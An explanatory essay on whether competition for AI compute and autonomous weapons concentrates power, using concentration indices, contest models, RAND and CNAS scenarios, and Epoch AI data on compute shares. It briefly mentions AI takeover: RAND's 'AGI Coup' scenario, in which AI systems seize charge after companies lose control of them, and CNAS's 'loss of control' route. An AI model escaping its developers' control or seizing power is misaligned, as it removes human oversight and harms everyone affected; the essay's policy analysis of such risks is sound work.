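# Whether competition for compute and autonomous weapons concentrates or disperses power

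## The question and how concentration is measured

Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised AI chips in data centres, that companies and governments use to train and run AI systems. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated. States, companies and armed groups compete for both, and analysts disagree about whether this competition will concentrate power in a few dominant actors, produce a lasting balance among several, or spread power to many. They disagree partly over facts, such as how hard a leading AI system is to copy, and partly because they count different actors, or count chips when they mean to measure influence.

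### The actors and the two resources

States buy weapons, regulate companies and decide which foreigners may buy advanced chips. Chip makers design and manufacture processors. Nvidia, an American company, is the best-known designer, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes many of the most advanced chips. Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon rent out machines in their data centres. AI developers such as OpenAI train AI systems, often on rented machines. Armed groups, from militias to insurgents, own no large data centres but can buy or assemble drones. These categories overlap. Google, for example, designs chips, rents out computing and trains its own models.

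Companies in this list can compete with states as well as supply them. *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, describes four possible holders of control over AI: American companies under light regulation, a US government that nationalises the field, Chinese organisations that unexpectedly pull ahead, and a consortium of governments, firms and universities.

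A developer trains an AI model by adjusting its internal numbers over huge amounts of data, and more compute generally yields a more capable model. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, estimate that today's largest models used more than ten billion times as much compute as the largest of 2010. Since autumn 2024, developers have also obtained better answers by letting a model compute for longer before it replies. Developers can run as many copies of a finished model as their chips allow, so a great deal of compute gives its holder something like the power of a very large staff, which can write software, search an opponent's networks for flaws, speed up weapons research or earn money.

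Autonomous weapons affect power more directly. A remotely piloted drone needs a person to watch a video link and choose the target, and an enemy can make the drone useless by jamming the link. A weapon that chooses its own targets needs neither the pilot nor the link, so its owner can launch many at once without recruiting, paying or persuading many people. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, observed that an autonomous version of the MQ-9 Reaper, an American armed drone, would look the same from outside as the piloted one because only the software would differ. Training that software takes compute, but copying it afterwards costs very little.

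### Three outcomes, three levels

Dominance means that one actor, or a very small group, can decide outcomes against everyone else's will. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* similarly models how a temporary first-mover lead might turn into economic dominance. Balance is a lasting state in which several actors can each prevent any other from dominating. Dispersal is the spread of a resource, or of control, to more actors or into more equal shares.

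Dispersal is different from balance, though people often confuse them. If a hundred armed groups acquire weapons that can wreck a power station, the ability to do harm has spread widely, but no group can protect itself and the situation may not last. Concentration, a rise in the share that the few largest actors hold, is also different from dominance, because two states could own nearly all the world's compute and still hold each other in check.

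Power can concentrate or disperse between states, between companies, or inside a single state, and it can move in different directions at different levels. Suppose twenty small countries that could not afford a modern air force buy fleets of cheap autonomous drones. Their larger neighbours can no longer coerce them so easily, so power has dispersed between states. But if the drones also mean that each ruler depends on a few hundred technicians instead of fifty thousand soldiers, who could have refused to fire on a crowd, then the same purchase has concentrated power inside each country.

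The second half of that example is plausible. Horowitz remarked that autocracies have an inherent reason to like weapons that reduce their reliance on human fighters, because they do not trust their own people. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, extends the worry from soldiers to workers in general, warning that a small group with a huge AI workforce might seize power over existing institutions or grow so rich that those institutions no longer matter.

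### Holding a resource and controlling outcomes

Most people who ask whether power is becoming concentrated care about control over what happens. Holding a share of the world's resources, such as chips or drones, does not always give that control.

In 1940 both sides in the Battle of France had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft. Horowitz recounts that Germany won quickly because it had worked out a new way of using them together, so a count of each side's equipment would have been a poor guide to the result. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes a similar point about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that reaches human levels of performance across a wide variety of tasks. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), CNAS argues that a state that built AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, at a cost that compared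 well with other means, and might sometimes fail. CNAS lists five routes by which AGI could shift power between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over the information people receive, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI itself, and downstream political effects. Loss of control, at least, could leave the AI's owner weaker than before.

There is already some evidence of the gap. Pruet and colleagues estimate that the United States has more than five million AI processors, which can generate in one day several times as much text as all the books ever written. They concede that this output has not yet changed the foundations of any nation's power, either because the models are still too weak or because nobody has found the right way to use them. The admission carries some weight because it comes from a company that benefits if compute is seen as important.

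Control over compute can also exceed holdings, since an actor that owns few chips may still decide who gets them. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* describes how whoever controls the compute or AI models that governments and industries cannot do without may be able to dictate terms to them. A chip maker that sells everything it produces has this kind of leverage, and so does a government that licenses the sales.

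### Counting the actors

The easiest measure of concentration is the share of the largest actor, or of the largest few. It ignores how the others divide the remainder, so economists often use the sum of squared shares, known as the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. Write each actor's share as a fraction, square it, and add the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

H is the sum of the actors' squared shares, and squaring gives large shares more weight. The effective number of actors is 1/H, the number of actors with equal shares that would give the same concentration. For example, if four actors have a quarter each, H is 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25 and the effective number is 4. When shares are unequal, the effective number is always lower than the actual number of actors.

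If three states held 50, 30 and 20 percent of the world's compute, the squares of their shares would be 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.38. Dividing 1 by 0.38 gives about 2.6, so compute would be as concentrated as if about 2.6 states held equal shares. The 0.38 is also the probability that two chips picked at random from the whole stock belong to the same state.

The result depends on what counts as one actor. Suppose the largest state's half is split equally between two rival companies, while each of the other states has a single company. Measured across companies, H falls to 0.255 and the effective number is about 3.9. If the two smaller states instead form an alliance and pool their chips, there are two blocs with half each, and the effective number is exactly 2. The chips stay in the same places in all these cases, so a claim that compute is "concentrated" means little unless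 we know whether it refers to companies, states or alliances.

The effective number also doesn't show whether there is a balance. If the three states are replaced with five, one with 60 percent and the other four with 10 percent each, H is 0.40 and the effective number is 2.5, almost the same as in the first case. But the two smaller states in the first case could together match the leader, while the four smaller states here fall well short of it even together. Whether there is a balance depends on the shares themselves and on who would side with whom.

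Georgetown Law's *Diffuse and Democratize*, a post on American AI strategy, puts one company's share of the world market for AI accelerators, the chips that do most AI computing, at roughly 80 percent. Since 0.8² is 0.64, the effective number of sellers is at most 1/0.64, or about 1.6, however the others split the rest. This share covers sales and doesn't measure who owns the chips afterwards.

Calculating shares also requires a common unit. Analysts of compute use the H100-equivalent, the processing speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. Autonomous weapons have no such unit, because weapons such as small exploding quadcopters and uncrewed submarines are too different for a combined count to be useful. For weapons, it is usually better to look at who can obtain them and what they achieve in use.

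### Three answers

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at CNAS, made the case for concentration in Foreign Policy (2023). He wrote that AI had until recently spread rapidly, and anyone could find open-source models online, but that large models such as those behind ChatGPT changed this because only big technology companies could afford the hardware to train them. In the longer term, he wrote, AI might either concentrate power in a few hands, as nuclear weapons did, or spread widely, as smartphones have.

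Scharre (2026) takes the opposite view of weapons. After the American conflict with Iran, he argued that affordable drones and AI were narrowing the military gap between the United States and its adversaries, and were giving smaller states and armed groups a chance to compete with stronger opponents. His two positions are broadly compatible, because the first concerns producing the most capable models, which is expensive, and the second concerns using cheap machines with modest software on board. They imply that a single verdict on "AI and power" is likely to mislead.

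Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, argues that AI is more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than a missile, because it is an enabling technology with uses in farming and finance as well as war. Technologies with commercial uses tend to spread fast, since companies everywhere have a reason to copy them. If the militarily useful forms of AI are close to the civilian ones, Horowitz expects many countries to acquire them and early leads to shrink. The competition would then look less like the space race, which two governments ran for national purposes, and more like the late nineteenth century, when France, Germany, Britain, Japan, the United States and others competed in steel, chemicals and electricity. If armies were roughly equal in quality, they might again seek an advantage in numbers.

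Horowitz gives almost as much space to the opposite case, in which military AI favors the leading powers. Software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed may have no civilian counterpart, and secret military research is hard to imitate. If the important uses are of this kind, or if the cost of compute prices out all but the richest, the gains would go to powers such as the United States, China and Russia, though the order among them could still change. In both cases he thinks how armed forces use a technology matters more than who has it, a claim he draws from his theory of military adoption. The officials and experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed also often named adoption as the decisive factor. Horowitz's argument covers narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks. He sets general intelligence aside, but doubts that any country would get far enough ahead in it to secure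 its position before others caught up.

In a third group of papers, the answer depends on how AI develops. The Council on Foreign Relations project *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* bases its alternative futures for 2035 on whether the ability to produce frontier AI concentrates or diffuses. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that the result will depend on how the technology develops, and he points to the belief in leading laboratories that models will keep improving predictably as compute and data grow. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version in RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*. They assume that AGI is possible and ask what follows if one actor leads its development or if several race closely. They combine these two situations with four geopolitical results to produce eight scenarios.

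| Development of AGI | Empowers the United States | Empowers US adversaries | Weakens both | Halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors race closely | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One actor leads | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

In Cold War 2, AGI stays so expensive that only the United States and China keep up, and they reach a tense parity. In The Wild Frontier, AGI becomes cheap or its files leak, and governments lose ground to companies, criminals and political radicals. The Corked Bottle begins with a serious accident, which leads to a treaty that the United States and China both sign and evade. In The New '90s, the US government takes direct control of development and everyone else falls more than a year behind. In Authoritarian Advantage, China gains because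 AGI suits surveillance and central control. In The AGI Coup, AI systems take charge after a few hasty companies lose control of them. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, China fears permanent inferiority and takes drastic action, perhaps against Taiwan.

The remaining scenario, the coalition of democracies, best shows the difference between a resource and an outcome. Laboratories in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all build AGI, so development is dispersed. But America and its allies restrict their rivals' access to chips and put the technology to use faster, so the gap between the two sides widens and power concentrates.

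Pavel and colleagues call centralisation perhaps the most crucial factor. Their grid cannot establish this, because it is designed so that each of the four results appears under both centralised and decentralised development. They base the claim instead on their own reasoning and on 26 interviews, mostly with AI experts, and they say they chose scenarios for their impact, not their likelihood. The United States and its adversaries might also all gain at the expense of the rest of the world. That result matters a good deal here, but they fold it into the others.

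The papers disagree about what would centralise development. The 2025 paper says that high compute requirements and strict export controls keep the number of developers small, while unexpected technical breakthroughs and open sharing raise it. It leaves open whether a close follower could get most of the benefit without leading, or whether a shortage of compute would stop it from catching up. Two years earlier, the RAND paper on geopolitics, which shares several of the same authors, had argued that AI lacked obvious inputs for governments to control because computing power was widely available to companies large and small.

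## When a small advantage becomes a large one

Economists use contest models to study whether a close follower can keep up with a leader or will fall further behind. In these models, rivals spend money, weapons or labour to win a prize, and a formula converts what each has spent into a share of the prize or a chance of winning all of it. The formula can determine whether two nearly equal rivals stay nearly equal or one ends up ruling the other.

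### What effort buys

Call the fighting efforts of two rivals F₁ and F₂. In the formula economists use most, the ratio form, side 1 wins the share

p₁ = F₁^m / (F₁^m + F₂^m)

The exponent m, called decisiveness, measures how strongly an advantage in effort raises the share of the prize a side wins. Suppose side 1's effort is 60 and side 2's is 40. At m = 0.5, side 1 wins 55 percent of the prize, which is less than its share of the effort. At m = 1 it wins 60 percent, the same as its share of the effort, and at m = 3 it wins 77 percent.

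Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in their handbook survey *Economics of Conflict*, explain decisiveness, m, in terms of luck. In their model, chance multiplies each side's effort by a random factor, such as bad weather or a broken code, and the side with the larger product wins. If the random factors follow a certain statistical distribution, the result is the ratio form, and m is higher when the factors vary less. Decisiveness is therefore a property of the whole contest, not of any one weapon, though a technology that took much of the luck out of battle would raise it.

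The formula can give each side's share of a prize or its probability of winning the whole prize, but the two have very different effects on concentration. Two companies that divide a market 60 to 40 count as 1.9 effective actors. If two armies instead fight once for a whole territory, with chances of 60 and 40 percent, one of them ends up with all of it. If neither side minds risk, each will spend the same amount either way, which is why economists often don't distinguish the two cases.

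An alternative, the difference form, depends on how many units separate the two sides:

p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(F₁ − F₂)))

Here e is about 2.718, and k serves the same purpose as m in the ratio form. If k is 0.05, side 1 has a 73 percent chance of winning with 60 units against 40, and the same chance with 1,060 against 1,040, because the gap is 20 both times. The ratio form with m = 1 gives 60 percent in the first case and barely more than 50 percent in the second. An unarmed side also does better under the difference form. Against an opponent with 40 units, it has a 12 percent chance of winning, compared with none under the ratio form.

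The two forms can describe the same contest. If capability is the logarithm of compute, so that every doubling of chips adds the same amount of capability, then a difference-form contest in capability is exactly a ratio-form contest in chips, with k in place of m. The choice between them therefore depends partly on whether we measure chips or capability.

Attackers and defenders seldom get the same value from the same effort. To allow for this, Garfinkel and Skaperdas multiply one side's term by a number φ between 0 and 1, and the other side's by 1 − φ. If the defender's φ is 0.6 and m is 1, a defender with 40 units has an even chance against an attacker with 60. If m rises to 2, the defender's chance drops to 40 percent, because greater decisiveness magnifies the gap in numbers but not the defender's bonus. Garfinkel and Skaperdas also describe a version where the fight can end in a draw,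 which becomes less likely as the two sides arm. That seems a poor description of the Western Front in the First World War, where huge armies produced years of deadlock.

In 2006, Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of nobody who had estimated any of these formulas from data on real conflicts. Economists have since written about how to do it. But claims that AI will make war or business more decisive are about a quantity that was hard to measure even for tanks and rifles.

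### Reinvesting the winnings

Rivals usually meet more than once, and what they win in one round helps them compete in the next. In a toy example, two sides start with resources in the ratio 1.5 to 1. Each puts everything it has into the contest, the ratio form divides their combined resources between them, and each puts its share into the next round. Dividing p₁ by p₂ gives (F₁/F₂)^m, so each round raises the ratio of their resources to the power m.

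| Decisiveness | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | Leader's share at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0.5 | 1.5 to 1 | 1.22 to 1 | 1.11 to 1 | 1.05 to 1 | 51% |
| m = 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| m = 2 | 1.5 to 1 | 2.25 to 1 | 5.1 to 1 | 25.6 to 1 | 96% |

The lead shrinks towards equality if m is below 1 and grows faster every round if m is above 1. At m = 2, a side that starts 1 percent ahead has a lead of only 1.08 to 1 after three rounds, so an observer might well report a stable balance. The lead reaches 3.6 to 1 after seven rounds and 163 to 1 after nine.

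Real rivals rarely stake everything at once. Suppose each side risks a quarter of its resources per round and keeps the rest. At m = 2 the leader's share still grows, from 60 percent to 62 and then 65, but more slowly. Suppose instead that three quarters of all resources arrive fresh each round from a source the contest does not affect, such as a protected home market, and that both sides receive the same amount. The leader's share then falls from 60 percent to 55 and then 52. Protecting its existing stock therefore only delays the weaker side's decline, while an independent income can restore equality. In the second case, the two sides return to equality after a small disturbance as long as m multiplied by the contested fraction of resources is less than 1.

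The toy example leaves out production, new entrants and the cost of fighting. It also leaves out self-reinforcing growth, such as AI helping to build better AI, which could widen a lead even without fighting.

### When rivalry lasts

Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, studied when groups or individuals can coexist as rivals with no ruler above them. He defined anarchy as a system in which participants seize and defend resources without regulation from above. His examples in *Anarchy and its breakdown*, republished online in 2009, include struggles between nations, gang warfare in Prohibition-era Chicago, gold miners fighting claim jumpers, and male elephant seals fighting over females. He distinguished anarchy from chaos because such rivalries can settle into a stable pattern.

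In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) modelled contestants who divide their effort between exploiting the resources they hold and fighting to gain or defend resources. He concluded that anarchy lasts only if decisiveness is low enough that extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns, and if incomes stay above the minimum that contestants need to survive. Otherwise anarchy may turn into a more organised system such as a hierarchy, or it may dissolve into what he called amorphy, in which nobody holds territory. Fish in the open sea live this way because their food moves about too much to be worth defending.

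A small change to the toy example shows how the two conditions are connected. Each side now spends a fixed fraction of its resources on fighting, while the contest still redivides the whole stock every round. If side 1 spends 24 percent and side 2 spends 20 percent, side 1 fights 1.2 times as hard for its size. Their resources then settle at a ratio of 1.2 to 1 if m is 0.5, 2.1 to 1 if m is 0.8, and 5.2 to 1 if m is 0.9. At m = 1 the ratio never settles, and side 1 eventually takes everything. Above 1, whichever side starts far enough ahead wins. A lasting balance can therefore be very unequal. At 5.2 to 1, the weaker side holds only 16 percent of the resources, and if it cannot survive on that, the balance ends even though decisiveness (m) is below the threshold of 1.

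In a 1991 article, Hirshleifer also described the "paradox of power", in which poorer contestants often gain on richer ones because they fight harder. Suppose a rich side has 60 units of resources and a poor side has 40. Each divides its units between production and fighting, all the output goes into a common pot of size Y, and a contest with m = 1 divides the pot.

If side 1 puts one more unit of resources into its forces, F₁, its share of the pot, p₁, rises by p₁p₂/F₁. That gains it p₁p₂Y/F₁, where Y is the size of the pot. Used for production instead, the unit would have added one unit to the pot, and side 1 would have received p₁ of it. Side 1 therefore stops adding to its forces when the gain equals the loss, which happens when F₁ = p₂Y. Likewise, side 2 stops when F₂ = p₁Y. Both equations can hold only if F₁ and F₂ are equal. With 100 units in total, each side puts 25 into fighting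 and the remaining 50 produce the pot. Each side takes half, so they finish with the same income, although the poor side has put 63 percent of its resources into fighting and the rich side 42 percent.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas report that a side's share can even fall as its productivity rises. The more a worker can produce, the more output the side gives up by making that worker a soldier.

The paradox has limits. In this example, the poor side can match the rich side's force only if the rich side is no more than (2 + m)/m times as rich. That limit is 3 to 1 when m is 1 and 2 to 1 when m is 2. Beyond it, the poor side puts all its resources into fighting and still has the smaller force. If the resources are 80 and 20, the poor side gets 45 percent of the pot at m = 1. It gets 21 percent at m = 3, about its share of the resources, and only 15 percent at m = 4, so high decisiveness can reverse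 the paradox.

The example also assumes that a poor side can turn any of its resources into fighting effort. A country that has money and engineers but cannot buy advanced chips may be unable to do so, however hard it is willing to compete. It might have to compete in a different kind of contest, perhaps with cheap weapons, where its resources count for more.

### Numbers and distance

Contest formulas leave out what happens during a battle. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, modelled this in *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916). He started with sword fighting, in which each soldier can engage only one enemy at a time. Under the linear law, which describes this kind of fighting, equally good soldiers die at the same rate on both sides, so if 100 fight 70, 30 of the 100 are left when the 70 are dead.

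Now give everyone a weapon that can hit any enemy on the field. Each side then loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it. If A and B are the sizes of the two forces, and a and b are the rates at which their units kill, then

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

Under Lanchester's square law, aA² − bB² stays constant during a battle, where A and B are the numbers of units on each side and a and b are how effective each side's units are. If 100 units fight 70 equally good ones to the end, the larger force finishes with √(100² − 70²) survivors, or about 71. It loses 29 units, instead of the 70 it would lose in one-for-one exchanges, because its heavier fire soon reduces the number of enemies shooting back.

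To make up for its numbers with better weapons and fight to a draw, the smaller force needs each of its 70 units to be 1.4 times as effective as an enemy unit under the linear law, and twice as effective under the square law. Under the square law, a commander also gains by fighting the enemy one part at a time. If two equal forces of 100 meet, but one of them arrives in two halves, the united force has 87 units left after defeating the first half and 71 after defeating the second.

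The square law is an argument for many cheap weapons over a few expensive ones, provided that most of them can find targets and fire at the same time. Swarms of drones would benefit only to the extent that they can do this, and drones that arrive a few at a time are in the same position as the divided force. Lanchester's equations also leave out luck and retreat. In them, the force that is stronger by the relevant law always wins and the loser fights to the last unit, whereas real commanders usually break off sooner.

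Distance tends to protect weaker states. The economist Kenneth Boulding, in *Conflict and Defense* (1962), argued that a state's strength declines with distance from its home base, and called the rate of decline the loss-of-strength gradient. Suppose a state with a strength of 100 at home faces one with a strength of 70, and their capitals are 1,000 kilometres apart. If each loses 5 units per 100 kilometres, the stronger state reaches its rival's capital with 50 units against 70 and cannot take it. The two are equally strong 800 kilometres from the stronger state's capital, so the stronger state can control most of the space between them, but the weaker one survives.

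If better transport halves the gradient, the stronger state arrives with 75 units of strength against its rival's 70 and can conquer it. The change comes entirely from losing less strength on the way, since neither state has become stronger at home. This is why railways, ships and aircraft matter to the balance of power even when every state has them.

Distance limits a small exploding drone more than it limits an AI model. The drone has a short range, and its owner must carry it close to the target. A model in a data centre can serve customers or search for flaws in a network on another continent about as well as next door. Distance may therefore protect a state that is behind in compute less than one that is behind in tanks, at least where the contest takes place over networks.

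### When the laggard gives up

Hirshleifer's contestants respond to the resources they have now. Rivals in a long race also look ahead, and one that expects to lose may stop trying. Economists call this the discouragement effect. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Christopher Harris and John Vickers, 1987) finds it in a model of two firms racing for a patent, where progress depends on both effort and luck. The leader tries harder than the follower, and both try hardest when they are close together.

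A best-of-three contest for a prize of 100, in which each round follows the ratio form with m = 1, shows why. If each side has won one round, the last round decides who gets the prize. Each side then spends 25, has an even chance of winning, and comes out 25 ahead on average.

In the round before that, one side leads by a single win. If the leader wins again, it gets the whole 100. If it loses, the two sides are level, which is worth 25 to each, so the leader has 75 at stake. The follower gets nothing if it loses, so it has only 25 at stake. The leader therefore spends about 14 and the follower less than 5, which gives the leader a 75 percent chance of finishing the contest in that round and an 87.5 percent chance of taking the prize overall. If both sides had kept trying equally hard, that overall chance would have been 75 percent.

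The first win helped the leader only by changing what each side could hope to gain. It brought no better weapons or extra money. The effect therefore works even where winners can't reinvest anything, and it adds to the advantage of those who can.

In *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly* (1993), by Christopher Budd, Harris and Vickers, two firms compete indefinitely instead of racing to a finishing line. Their profits depend on the gap between them, and each can spend money to move the gap in its favour. Several forces operate in the model, but the main tendency is for the gap to move towards whatever position gives the two firms the highest combined profit.

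That result doesn't require the two firms to cooperate. Suppose a firm with the market to itself earns 100, while two equal firms compete on price and earn 44 each. A leader that drives out its rival gains 56, and a laggard that draws level gains 44, so the leader has more reason to spend. If the two firms sell to customers with different tastes, each might earn 60 when they are level. The leader then has 40 to gain and the laggard has 60, so the gap tends to close. Which case applies to AI developers depends on whether rivals with equally good models would drive prices down or find separate customers.

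This reasoning applies less well to states. A company that gives up a race can leave the market and invest elsewhere, but a state cannot leave, and if it expects to lose its independence, falling behind may make it more willing to fight. The patent race is a better model for contests over markets or prestige than over survival.

Economists have also tested the discouragement effect in laboratory experiments with paid volunteers. *Power Consolidation in Groups* (Papazyan, 2024) cites a survey of these experiments by Emmanuel Dechenaux, Dan Kovenock and Roman Sheremeta (2015). Such experiments can show whether people respond to the incentives in the model, but not how strong the effect is for a government or a company, whose leaders compete for larger stakes over many years.

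### From two rivals to many

The discouragement effect also operates inside a single state. Acemoglu and Robinson (2023), in *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?*, model a contest between elites and the rest of society. The elites build state capacity, which makes the country more productive but also helps them control people. Society can respond by building its own capacity for collective action. The state remains weak if society starts far ahead and becomes despotic if the elites do. If the two start close together, each keeps building because the other does, and the state becomes inclusive.

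An earlier working paper on the same model, *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States*, claims that states in continuing competition with society develop more capacity than despotic ones, because a despot without serious opponents has little reason to keep investing in it. Biologists call the kind of race that develops between state and society the Red Queen effect.

Freddie Papazyan, an economist at Texas Tech University, extended the model from two players to any number and found that competition can have the opposite effect in a large group. Each player in his model inherits a stock of power, part of which has decayed, and decides how much to add. The players then compete for a prize of fixed size. The winner consumes it, and every player passes their power to an heir.

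The results rest mainly on three assumptions. Costs are convex, so adding two units of power in a year costs more than twice as much as adding one. The contest follows the difference form, with λ in place of k. The players are short-lived and care only about the prize in their own period.

With three players, the outcome depends on how much power each starts with. If all three are close, they push one another to the maximum level of power and remain equal. If one is far ahead, the other two gradually give up and the leader becomes a dictator. If two are close and the third is well behind, the two race each other and the third ends up with nothing, an outcome Papazyan calls an oligarchy. None of this requires the leader to have a cost advantage.

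One more unit of power raises a player's chance of winning by λp(1 − p), where p is its current chance. This gain is largest when p is one half, when the player is a match for all its opponents combined. Among equals, the gain shrinks as the number of players grows. It is 0.25λ with two players, 0.09λ with ten, and about 0.01λ with a hundred. The resources needed to maintain the power don't fall, so in a large enough group of equals, no player finds it worthwhile to maintain its power.

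*The Economics of Power Consolidation* (Papazyan 2025), a later version with the same main result, simulates groups of two to ten players. Papazyan sets λ to 4 and uses a cost function that makes the marginal cost of maintaining full power 0.3. A group of 12 equals is stable because the gain from the last unit, 0.306, exceeds this cost, but at 13 the gain falls to 0.284 and the group is no longer stable. The exact threshold means little because it comes from one set of made-up parameters.

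Above the threshold, equality at full power breaks down, but dictatorships and small oligarchies can survive in groups of any size if there is no upper limit on power. The oligarchs must be few enough that each still has a reason to keep up with the others. Papazyan's stability condition again gives a limit of 12 with these numbers. His printed formula for the largest stable oligarchy gives 26, but this appears to be an error, because the members of an oligarchy that size would gain only half of what they give up to maintain their power.

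A dictator who holds all the power in this model can still lose. With the same numbers and a group of 100, a dictator at the maximum power level of 1 faces 99 people with no power. The difference form gives each of those people a small chance of winning, and together they win 64 percent of the time. If power has no maximum, the dictator keeps accumulating it until they win 92 percent of the time. Accordingly, Papazyan finds that dictators hold more power in larger groups, because many powerless people exert pressure together even though each is weak.

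Hirshleifer found that high decisiveness destroys a balance, but in Papazyan's model it protects one. Doubling λ, his measure of decisiveness, from 4 to 8 raises the largest stable group of equals from 12 to 25. The apparent disagreement comes from what happens to the prize. If the winner can use its winnings to fight the next round, as in the toy example, higher decisiveness makes its lead grow faster. Papazyan's players consume their winnings, so higher decisiveness mainly gives near-equals a stronger reason to match one another. He recognises that unequal outcomes would become more likely if winners also gained power by winning. Even in his model, a higher λ speeds up concentration among players who are already unequal.

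AI developers that use their revenue to buy more chips are closer to Hirshleifer's case. A state that wins a border dispute is closer to Papazyan's, because it may gain little that it can use in the next dispute.

His other assumptions also fit some actors better than others. Convex costs are plausible for compute, since a company or state that tries to double its data centres in a year must compete for scarce chips, electricity and builders. They fit software poorly, because it costs almost nothing to copy. The difference form, which economists also use to study consumer choice, suits companies whose customers compare products by quality. It suits large armies less well, because a gap of 20 tanks matters much more between forces of 60 and 40 than between forces of 1,060 and 1,040.

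The assumption that players are short-lived might suit a minister who expects to leave office soon, or a manager judged on this year's results, but it poorly describes a state with a 20-year armaments plan. Papazyan reports that if the players are patient enough, full equality becomes the only stable outcome, because the cost of reaching maximum power ends while the benefit lasts forever. He thinks this case offers little insight, but it may be the more relevant one for states, and it reverses his conclusion.

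The model assumes a fixed prize, but Papazyan shows that equality can survive in a large group if the prize grows fast enough with the number of players. With the simulation's numbers, a group of 100 equals would need a prize about 7.6 times as large. An AI boom could in principle have this effect if it created enough new wealth, and if that wealth was open to competition and did not just go to whoever was already ahead. Papazyan leaves two things for later work: production, and coalitions in which the weak might combine against the strong.

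Papazyan relates his result to rising inequality in the United States and elsewhere, and writes that these trends will not correct themselves. He does not test this statistically, and leaves fitting the model to data for future work. His mechanism also requires many competitors, so it applies most naturally to the citizens or interest groups of a large country, who are numerous enough for each to feel that keeping up is pointless. Only a few states compete to build the most advanced AI. In a group that small, the gain from matching a rival is close to its maximum, so the model gives little reason to expect a balance between them to collapse, as long as they start close together.

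## Who holds the world's AI compute

The United States has far more AI compute than China. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, reports that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch published these shares in October 2026 and based them on customs records and data on domestic production.

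The shares measure where compute is located, but its owners and users may be in other countries. For example, an American company may own a data centre in Malaysia and rent it to a Chinese company.

### By country

Squaring the two shares gives 0.518 for the United States and 0.01 for China. The effective number of countries depends little on how the other 18 percent is split. It would be 1.78 if one country held all of it and 1.89 if very many countries each held a tiny share.

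An earlier estimate in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) added up the performance of individual large machines and put about 75 percent of it in the United States and 15 percent in China. Epoch AI gives the same split for May 2025, and adds that Germany, Japan and France, which used to lead in scientific supercomputing, now play marginal roles. The later figure of 10 percent for China follows shipments of chips instead of counting machines that researchers could identify, so the difference does not necessarily mean that China's share fell. The Federal Reserve (2026), which charted Epoch's data on large machines, warned that the Chinese figures are lower bounds because they cover only verified systems. Most public figures on this subject come from Epoch, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be.

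Epoch AI estimates that total AI compute capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which means that roughly 70 percent of the compute in existence at the end of a year arrived during that year. Even a country with a large stock would therefore fall far behind if it missed two years of deliveries.

### By owner

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in the first quarter of 2024, according to Epoch AI. The share located in the United States is nearly the same, but this is a coincidence, since these companies also build abroad and other firms own chips inside the country.

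Epoch AI estimates ownership by assigning chip makers' sales to buyers, using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. It simulates the uncertain quantities many times and takes the median. It counts a chip from when the maker books the sale, which can be months before the chip runs in a data centre. It assigns each data centre to one company even when outside investors own part of it, and it excludes smuggled chips from China's total.

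Google has about a quarter of the total and Meta about a tenth. If the other three had 12 percent each and everyone else's holdings were tiny, the effective number of owners would be 8.6, and the true figure must be somewhat lower. Compute is therefore much less concentrated among companies than among countries. But the top companies are all American, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the share held by governments and universities had shrunk.

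### By user

The best-known AI developers mostly rent their compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how much five of them had at the end of 2025, though Epoch calls these estimates more tentative than its usual data. OpenAI had disclosed that its data centres could draw 1.9 gigawatts, which Epoch converts into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 10 to 15 percent of the compute then running. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, probably had at least a million H100-equivalents, an estimate based partly on a memo by its rival OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI had 600,000 to 700,000. The AI laboratories inside Google and Meta perhaps used about half of the compute their parent companies owned.

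Together the five used less than half of the world's compute. Smaller developers used some of the rest, and a good deal went to systems that choose advertisements and posts for social media. These percentages are also rough because chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but probably only 12 to 16 million were in operation.

OpenAI rented compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Of the independent developers, only xAI owned most of the compute it used. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the larger Colossus 2. Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year.

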